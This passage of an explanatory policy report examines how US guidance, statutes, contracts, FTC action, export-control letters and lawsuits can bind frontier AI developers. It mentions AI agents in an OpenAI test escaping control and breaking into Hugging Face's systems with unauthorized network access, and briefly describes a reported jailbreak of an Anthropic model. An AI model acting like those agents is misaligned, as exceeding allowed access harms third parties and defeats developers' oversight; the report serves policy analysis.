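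The three agencies could not have made these practices compulsory just by wording them more firmly. NIST writes standards but does not regulate AI developers, and the NSA has no general power to regulate them. CISA's main power to require incident reports depends on the unfinished CIRCIA rule. The practices call for companies to meet whatever legal reporting duties they already have and then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

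In November, the Force discussed options for letting operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks and weaknesses "without fear of legal consequences", as CNA put it. These operators would usually be the victims, and the discussion did not extend to protecting the developer of an agent that attacked them. Michael also described progress on national reporting standards for developers, but the Force did not issue any.

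The Force can offer only limited protection, because a federal agency can promise not to bring its own enforcement cases, but only legislation can stop a customer from suing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break surveillance laws, but it was due to expire in December 2026.

On 3 December, the signatories agreed on dates for carrying out the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they planned to put internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control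 Deadlines* (2026), still called the Accord nonbinding. But the dates make the promises easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. A company that only aimed to have its board committee meet by 31 January can still miss that date without breaking its promise.

### How courts distinguish guidance from a rule

If companies complain that a document a federal agency calls guidance is really a rule, a court may have to decide whether they can challenge it yet and whether the agency should have gone through notice and comment before issuing it.

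The Supreme Court dealt with the first issue in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can usually challenge only "final agency action". An action is final if it meets two conditions:

1. It completes the agency's decision-making and is not merely tentative.
2. It determines someone's rights or obligations, or has legal consequences.

*Bennett* concerned an opinion by federal wildlife officials about a dam and irrigation project that could harm protected fish. The opinion was formally advice to another agency, but following its conditions protected that agency from the penalties it would otherwise risk for harming the fish. The Court held that the opinion was final because it changed the agency's legal position.

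The second issue depends on the legislative-rule doctrine. A legislative rule creates a new duty with the force of law. An agency can make one only if Congress has given it the power, and must use notice and comment to do so. It doesn't need notice and comment to explain what an existing law means or to announce how it plans to use its discretion. In *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. asked whether the agency would have had an adequate legal basis for enforcement without the document. If not, the document is treated as a legislative rule. Courts also consider whether the wording leaves officials free to decide individual cases differently, and whether they do so in practice.

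The Force's 9 October statement almost certainly fails the *Bennett* test. Although its wording sounds final, a week later the Force was still arranging to design the reporting system and had not decided whether to recommend mandatory reporting. The statement also has no legal consequence of its own, so a company that ignored it might anger officials but would be in the same legal position as before.

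It is also unclear whether the Force is an agency. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president. Courts have also held that freedom of information law does not cover White House bodies that only advise him. The Force coordinates policy and makes recommendations, so it probably resembles those bodies, although several of its leaders run agencies with powers of their own.

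Under the legislative-rule doctrine, the words "must" and "not optional" point towards a binding rule. But no federal statute imposes a general duty to report AI incidents, so the statement could not merely explain an existing duty. To create one, the government would have needed authority from Congress and, ordinarily, notice and comment. It claimed no such authority and took no comments. A court would therefore either read the statement as a policy announcement without legal force or hold it invalid as a rule.

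This could change if an agency acted on the statement. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the same appeals court reviewed and set aside a document that the Environmental Protection Agency had called guidance, partly because officials treated it as binding. If a federal agency penalized companies for failing to report to the Force, those companies could challenge the penalty and argue that the agency was enforcing a rule it had never properly made.

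The October practices are a much easier case. They are guidance under both tests, because the document describes them as voluntary, sets no consequences for ignoring them and says its technical details are expected to change.

### Statutes and regulations that give guidance legal force

A statute can turn a company's own policy into a binding rule. California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how the company manages catastrophic risk. Each failure to comply can bring a fine of up to $1 million, the same maximum as for failing to report an incident (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

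The framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it takes account of national standards and industry practice. Federal guidance could therefore become binding through the framework. If a developer promised in its framework to follow the October practices on shutting agents down, California's Attorney General could sue the developer for failing to follow them.

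A framework can also impose duties that SB 53 itself does not. Suppose OpenAI had promised in its framework to stop any test in which agents gained unauthorized network access. The company could then have been liable because its staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, even though SB 53 probably did not require it to report the event.

The weakness is that each company decides how much to promise. A developer that commits to "appropriate" monitoring faces less legal risk than one that commits to stopping a test within an hour, so the law gives companies a reason to be vague. Companies can also weaken a framework later if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice partly avoids this problem because its signatories commit to a common text.

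California and New York can also give federal guidance legal force by issuing a regulation that designates it as an accepted way to comply with their reporting duties. In California, a designated document must contain equivalent reporting standards and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack.

The October practices would probably not qualify for designation. Their definitions are broader than California's, but a request to share information voluntarily is not equivalent to a duty to report within 15 days. Michael's planned reporting standards would be a better candidate if they included a deadline. After a designation, a developer that had opted in could return to the ordinary state rules, and the Office of Emergency Services must revoke the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

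That last provision addresses a general problem with giving guidance legal force, which is that the issuing body can rewrite it. If NIST weakened a designated document, California would not have to accept the weaker version. A 2018 Ohio data protection law handles the problem differently. It gives a company a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if the company's security programme reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. When the framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

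### Contracts

A buyer can require its suppliers to follow guidance, as the US Department of Defense has done on a large scale. In June 2015, NIST published SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for sensitive government information on contractors' computers. The department wrote these requirements into its contracts and gave contractors until 31 December 2017 to implement them. The same contract clause requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovery. NIST's recommendations took about two and a half years to become binding on companies that NIST could not regulate.

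Contractors that falsely say they comply can also be sued under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. In March 2025, the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle such a case. It had reported a score of 104 out of 110 for implementing the NIST requirements. A consultant later put the score at minus 142, and the company was slow to correct the figure.

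The government could treat the October practices in the same way. The Pentagon buys AI services, and the official designing the new reporting system works there. A clause in a single contract would need only the company's agreement, while a standard clause for all contractors would normally go through public comment. Either clause would bind only companies that choose to sell to the government on those terms. It would also have to cover testing and internal use, because a clause limited to the product delivered to the government would not have covered any of the main 2026 incidents.

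### The FTC and broken promises

Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." In a 1983 policy statement, itself a form of guidance, the commission said it would treat a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission applied the statement in a case the following year and courts later adopted the approach, making it a rare example of guidance whose meaning became settled through use.

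A White House promise can be the starting point for a deception case. Seven companies made an earlier set of AI commitments in July 2023, and within four days *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce them. The same reasoning applies to the Accord, which states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". If a company told customers in January that an outside auditor was monitoring its models, but had not hired one, the FTC would have a strong case.

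A missed deadline alone would be harder to prosecute. The FTC would have to show that the promise was misleading and that it mattered to customers. A business that lets AI agents into its systems may well care whether someone independent has checked the controls, but few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's board committees. The FTC also has no general power to make companies keep promises, and it cannot accuse a company of breaking a promise the company never made. The Accord contains nothing on incident reporting, so a signatory could conceal a control incident without contradicting any of the four layers.

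The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order, often through a settlement called a consent order, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. The commission finalized a consent order with Facebook over its privacy practices in August 2012. In July 2019, almost seven years later, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

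Consent orders formally bind only the companies that sign them, but lawyers read them to learn what the FTC considers unacceptable. By 2014, the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog were describing the commission's privacy settlements as a new kind of common law. But in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court said consent orders did little to clarify what Section 5 requires, because companies sign them without admitting liability and the orders mostly concern future conduct. The court thought the FTC's complaints and published advice were more helpful.

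The commission can also reverse its own orders. In December 2025 its two members reopened and set aside a consent order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, about a year after the order became final. According to Mintz (2026), they found no violation of Section 5 and concluded that the order conflicted with the administration's AI policy. A developer that had changed its products to avoid a similar order would have been following a standard that lasted only about a year.

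In 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), it concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and is expected to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. Courts can enforce these demands. If the investigation led to a consent order that required incident reporting, the order would probably influence other developers more than the 9 October statement, because they could see what the FTC had objected to and what the company had agreed to do about it.

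A company that sells shares to the public can also face securities fraud claims if it misleads investors about its safety controls, whatever the legal status of the Accord. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026.

### How far guidance can replace rules

The most obvious advantage of guidance is speed. The agencies published their incident practices 97 days after the Hugging Face break-in began, whereas the SEC took 504 days just to get from a proposal to a final rule. The 97 days somewhat understate the time the agencies needed, because some of the work came before July. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces it to a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a NIST workshop in May 2026. But even 15 months from the plan would be quick for a federal regulation on a new subject.

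Guidance is also easier to correct. The October document is labelled version 1.0 and leaves the scoring of an incident's severity for future work. Because it is guidance, it could define a control incident without first settling how serious one must be. A law that did the same could expose companies to fines under a definition nobody yet knew how to apply. Hoefer adds that shared definitions and careful records can help evaluators decide what to test and give insurers evidence about which precautions reduce risk. Those benefits depend on companies using the definitions, but they don't require a penalty.

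Critics object that guidance binds companies without the safeguards of rule-making. Nicholas Parrillo, a Yale law professor who interviewed 135 people in agencies, industry and advocacy groups, found that companies often feel they have to follow guidance, especially if they need an agency's approval or deal with it continually. Frontier developers are in a similar position. When the FTC's chair helped issue the October demand, the FTC was investigating the industry, and the government had restricted Anthropic's models by letter in June. A company might comply for these reasons alone, and then have no final agency action to challenge in court.

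The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy shows how guidance can create legal risk before anyone enforces it. Inside Privacy explains that, under the proposal, a company could be deceiving consumers if it designs a system to pursue undisclosed objectives that they would not expect. One example is a company that alters its system's output to avoid liability under a state law. Arnold & Porter (2026) warns that companies may be unsure how to satisfy both the FTC and the states until courts test the theory. The FTC asked for comments on its proposal, whereas the Force issued its October statement without public consultation.

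The other objection is that guidance fails when compliance becomes burdensome. Security Boulevard (2026) argues that companies have complied inconsistently with earlier voluntary AI commitments, with significant gaps such as in model security. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. One of the ten practices covers coordination with affected parties, but a victim who hears nothing for two months cannot enforce it.

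Both objections can be right, because they apply to different companies. A developer that depends on federal contracts or fears an investigation may treat a White House statement as an order. One that has little to do with the government, or expects disclosure to be very damaging, may ignore it. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor what a company knew and when. Under a voluntary system, the company with the most embarrassing incident has the strongest reason to stay silent, even though regulators often most need to hear about that incident.

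Guidance is therefore better suited to technical practice than to the basic duty to report. Engineers can reasonably disagree about how to isolate a test environment, and good methods will change as models improve. Whether a company must notify people harmed by its agents is a simpler question, and there is less reason to let the company decide. A statute could impose that duty and let an agency update the technical details, as long as the statute specified who decides when a new version takes effect and gave companies time to adjust.

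## Can a government bind a developer within days?

A government can bind a developer within days if it already holds a power that seems to apply. The US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic late in the afternoon on 12 June 2026, and by that night the company had withdrawn two models from all customers worldwide.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

The models were Claude Mythos 5, whose hacking abilities had worried even Anthropic, and Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards meant to stop people from using those abilities. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

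Officials then heard of a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The information came from an Amazon researcher and reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

The two sides dispute how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a narrow technique of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company said the technique had turned up a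 few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. It required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The law Lutnick cited allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone.

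Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick granted an exemption for Mythos 5 that covered a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, became available again first, though only to vetted users.

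On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for and address security problems, among other things, according to DW.

The letter may also have influenced other developers. On the same day as the partial exemption, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. CNA quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, complaining about "the government picking the customers".

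### The is-informed letter and its two legal grounds

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls. Most of its controls are published rules that cover listed goods, destinations or uses. BIS can also send a single company a confidential "is-informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for something the published rules allowed without one. The requirement takes effect when the company is informed, with no proposal or comment period.

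Egan (2026) notes in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* that such letters often come before a public rule. In August 2022, for example, BIS used one to stop Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. The letter dealt with the urgent case, and 42 days later BIS issued a general rule on such chips that also covered Nvidia's competitors.

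Lutnick gave two legal grounds in June, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses on Mondaq:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

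The second ground is much narrower than the order based on it. A risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian military intelligence might justify keeping the models from users in those countries or users who might be acting for them. But the order also covered a nurse in Portugal and an Anthropic engineer from Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials a factual basis for worrying about military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented.

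The first ground has no such geographical limit, but it has a procedural one. The Act provides for an interagency process, with public notice, to identify emerging technologies. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Republicans and two Democrats in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process. Nobody has pointed to a public notice that covered the two models before 12 June. Fable 5 had launched only three days earlier, so there was hardly time for one.

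### Why applying export law to model access was new

An export usually means sending something out of the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. Someone who uses Claude sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, but doesn't receive the model's weights or source code.

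BIS had long treated this kind of service as outside its rules. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to a technology does not alone count as a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. A Biden-era rule of January 2025 would have controlled model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to some remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to do so.

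One of the two main arguments on the department's side is that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein suggests this because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which might cover instructions for a cyberattack. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any category of answer. On this argument, a ban on all use would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

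The other argument concerns distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access resembles transferring the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national the finished program as a deemed export.

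The department's legal case would have been strongest for an order covering only the weights, which come closest to what export law already calls technology. But that order would have affected only the few foreign employees who work with the weights directly, and the public could have kept using Fable 5. The department therefore needed the more doubtful theory to achieve what it wanted.

### What no court decided

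A customer brought the lawsuit that could have tested the order. Legion, a US company that builds software for litigators, sued on 23 June after its engineers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. It argued that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion also claimed that the order exceeded what the 2018 Act and other laws allowed. It dropped the case after the government lifted the restriction, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026).

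That suit therefore ended without a ruling on any of these questions:

- whether a model that runs on its developer's own servers is "technology" under export law
- whether letting someone use it is a release or an export
- whether the department had to complete the public process for emerging technologies first
- whether the evidence of a jailbreak showed an unacceptable risk.

Legion might have lost even if its reading of the regulations was right. The U.S. Code exempts functions under the export control statute from the rule-making and judicial review sections of the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts can still hear a claim that an official exceeded the powers Congress granted or violated the Constitution, but such a claim is harder to win than an ordinary complaint that an agency explained its decision badly, especially when the official cites national security.

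Another dispute between Anthropic and the government shows how long a judgment can take. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models without restrictions, the administration designated it a supply chain risk. In April, a court hearing one of Anthropic's challenges refused to pause the designation. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a conflict, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

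On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in a separate case that the government had acted illegally (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She called the record supporting the government's actions "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Her judgment came 181 days after the designation, while the June export restriction lasted only about a tenth of that time. A government that withdraws a doubtful order within a few weeks will often avoid a ruling on it, and can try the same legal theory again.

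### Other ways to act before taking comments

Congress has given some safety agencies standing power to issue emergency orders. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can act immediately, with or without notice, if it finds an emergency that affects air safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can impose an emergency standard if workers face a grave danger, but is supposed to replace it with a permanent one within six months. No federal statute gives an agency comparable power over AI developers, so officials have adapted laws written for other purposes.

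In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that supports military supply, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The Commerce Department had 90 days to put the requirement into effect. It proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before the department had finished the rule. The requirement covered planned tests, not incidents, but it shows that an administration can impose reporting duties on frontier developers within about three months.

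The Administrative Procedure Act also lets any agency with rule-making power skip the comment period for "good cause", when notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency must state its reasons in the rule. It often publishes an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and invites comments afterwards. The Government Accountability Office found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal, often citing good cause.

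Courts interpret good cause narrowly. An agency usually cannot claim it for an emergency caused by its own delay, and a tight deadline from Congress is not normally enough either. Under Moran's bill, a Secretary who had used up most of the 180 days therefore could not count on skipping public comment.

In an emergency, a US agency can issue a rule without taking comments first, but only if Congress has given it the power to make that rule. On 13 January 2022, the Supreme Court decided cases on two Covid-19 vaccination rules that agencies had published without prior comment 69 days earlier. It let the health department's interim rule for hospital staff take effect, and accepted that the approach of winter was a good reason to hurry. It blocked OSHA's emergency standard for large employers because it thought Congress had probably not given OSHA power over a general public health risk.

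In November 2026 the Commerce Department used an interim rule in the same broad area as its June letter. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's report of the measure on 16 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), it requires licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in countries including China. It applies to everyone who makes such shipments. The rule controls hardware, so it does not settle whether using a model is an export.

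### Four emergency orders from other industries

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Pipeline security | Automated driving | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Ethiopian Airlines crash, 10 March 2019 | Colonial Pipeline attack, 7 May 2021 | No single event; first pedestrian death, 18 March 2018 | Fukushima accident, 11 March 2011 |
| Order | 13 March 2019 | 27 May 2021, in force the next day | 29 June 2021 | 12 March 2012 |
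| Event to order | 3 days | 20 days | 1,199 days | 367 days |
| Permanent rule | 20 November 2020 | Proposed 7 November 2024; comments closed 5 February 2025 | None by June 2025, when the order's third amendment took effect | 9 August 2019 |
| Order to permanent rule | 1.7 years | 3.4 years to the proposal alone | Not applicable | 7.4 years |

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash, but 135 days after a Lion Air plane of the same type crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling airlines to revise their instructions to pilots. After the Ethiopian crash, it at first saw no basis for a grounding, even as China and the European Union stopped the planes from flying. It reversed its position when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two crashes had a common cause.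 In November 2020, after taking comments, the FAA issued a directive listing the changes each plane needed before it could fly again.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines until criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers and the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. A statute already let the agency issue security directives without notice or comment, subject to review by a board of senior officials. Its first directive required about 100 critical operators to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, a limit it later relaxed to 24. A second directive, in July 2021, prescribed technical measures. Operators objected that some of these measures did not suit industrial control systems, and a year later TSA rewrote them as goals companies could meet in their own way.

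The automated driving order is the closest to a reporting rule for AI. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used its power to demand information from manufacturers and ordered just over 100 named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, which the third amendment extended to five days. In September 2024, the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for leaving important details out of its reports on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

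The nuclear orders came slowly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not think American reactors were in immediate danger. A task force studied the accident for three months and concluded that the plants could keep running while improvements were made. The commission then ordered operators to prepare for a prolonged loss of power, monitor their spent fuel pools and, at reactors with designs similar to Fukushima's, install reliable vents. The 2019 rule made the first two requirements permanent.

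### What the fast orders needed

All four agencies acted under statutes that already covered the companies concerned, and none had to reach more than about a hundred companies. Those conditions did not guarantee speed, since the nuclear commission met both and still took a year. The FAA and TSA acted within three weeks because they could identify a danger that was still present. Planes of the same type were flying every hour, and the attack on Colonial had just shown that other pipelines might be vulnerable.

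The break-in at Hugging Face met two of these conditions. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the danger was easy to identify once OpenAI had traced the agents to its own test. But officials had no obvious power to use. An export licence requirement could have denied foreign nationals access to OpenAI's models, but it would not have required the company to stop a test in the United States, tell the victim or file a report.

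The nearest federal equivalent to NHTSA's power is section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the commission order companies to file special reports. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about companion chatbots. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires White House clearance before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more parties, so the FTC could avoid that step by questioning only the largest frontier developers. It could plausibly order them to describe, within weeks, every control incident of the past year. It is less certain that the FTC could make them report each new incident within a few days of discovery, and section 6(b) would not let it halt a test.

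### What speed cost

The June letter gave Anthropic no specific reasons, so the company had to guess which jailbreak the government had in mind, and other developers could not tell what would prompt a similar letter. The four House members asked whether rival models had the same abilities and whether the department had tested them against the same standard. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless". The need to act quickly does not fully excuse the lack of reasons, since the FAA issued its grounding order three days after the crash and still explained in it what new evidence had changed its view.

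It applied only to Anthropic, even though Anthropic said that competing models could find the same flaws. It also deprived people who posed no risk of a product they depended on. Anthropic has said that it supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that the power is part of a transparent statutory process. Such a process could have let the department restrict only the dangerous use, or at least hear from customers like Legion before it acted.

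Fast orders are also easy to undo. This helps when the first version is wrong, as TSA's and NHTSA's changes to their deadlines suggest, but it leaves developers less certain of their obligations next year. Lutnick ended the June requirement by letter and could impose another in the same way. An emergency measure that nobody withdraws can become a substitute for a proper rule. By mid-2025, companies testing automated cars had spent almost four years under a reporting order that never went through notice and comment.

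## How do courts set a standard after an incident?

Anyone with a legal claim can start a lawsuit, whereas an emergency order requires an official with the power to issue it. American courts can apply general rules much older than AI to decide what a frontier developer owed to the people its models harmed. A decision becomes a rule for other developers only if a higher court publishes an opinion that lower courts must follow, and few cases get that far.

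### From complaint to precedent

| Stage | What happens | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The plaintiff sets out the facts and the legal claims | Nobody, though the defendant must respond and keep relevant evidence |
| Motion to dismiss | The defendant argues that the claims would fail even if the alleged facts were true | The parties |
| Evidence | Both sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath; the judge can end the case if no important fact is in dispute | The parties |
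| Verdict and judgment | A jury or judge decides the facts, and the court orders payment or other relief | The parties |
| Appeal | A higher court looks for legal errors | The parties |
| Published opinion | The higher court publishes its reasoning as precedent | All lower courts in that system, and so in practice anyone they could hold liable |

*Benavides v. Tesla* has passed through most of these stages. On 25 April 2019, a driver in Florida who was using Tesla's Autopilot bent down to pick up his phone. His car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

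The plaintiffs sued Tesla in 2021. Tesla said it could not find key data from the car, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. Tesla appealed, and in November 2026 it was still asking the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit to overturn the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

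A jury usually gives no reasons, so other carmakers can't learn from the verdict what change to Autopilot would have been enough. Other judges don't have to follow it. But it could hurt Tesla in later cases, because a court may stop a defendant that lost on an issue from contesting it again when somebody else sues. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed federal courts to do this.

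Even a published opinion from the Eleventh Circuit might not settle the law, because the jury applied Florida law and Florida's own courts ultimately decide what that law means. Federal trial judges in the circuit would have to follow the opinion, but a Florida state judge could disagree with it.

### Negligence and product liability

In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable person or company would have, that this caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

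Judge Learned Hand expressed the second element as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is required if B < P × L, where B is its cost, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that a better-isolated test environment costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million break-in from 6% to 1%. It would prevent an average of $5 million in losses (0.05 × $100 million), so a developer that did without it would be negligent.

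Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody knows P before the first incident of a new kind. Each incident makes the next one easier to foresee. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is true, the company would find it hard to argue that another loss of control was unforeseeable.

The fourth element rules out many claims, because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that lost customers, but suffered no injury or property damage, when a gas leak emptied a Los Angeles neighbourhood. A company that lost a day's work because Hugging Face was offline would probably fail for the same reason. Hugging Face itself has a better option, because California's computer crime law lets the owner of a computer recover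 the cost of checking it after a break-in. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design or an inadequate warning even if it was careful. The main dispute in AI cases is whether a chatbot counts as a product.

An early case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had been using the company's chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025, the judge refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas its characters expressed. The company had also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output, but the judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

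In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Lawyers can cite it, but other judges can reject it. OpenAI is asking another federal court in Florida to take a different view in lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product, and that the company is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

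*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar questions in state court. Adam Raine's parents sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, 137 days after their 16-year-old son's suicide. Their claims include wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denies responsibility and says Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

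On 30 January 2026, a judge ordered California courts to handle *Raine* together with other ChatGPT cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 cases in all, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12 and says the judge paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Coordination lets one judge decide shared questions once, but those decisions are not precedent for other courts. News reports up to late November mentioned no trial verdict in these cases.

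Product liability fits the 2026 break-ins less well than it fits chatbot deaths, because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI had not supplied to customers. Negligence does not require a company to have supplied a product, so a court could apply it to how a company runs its tests.

### How guidance and custom show what care required

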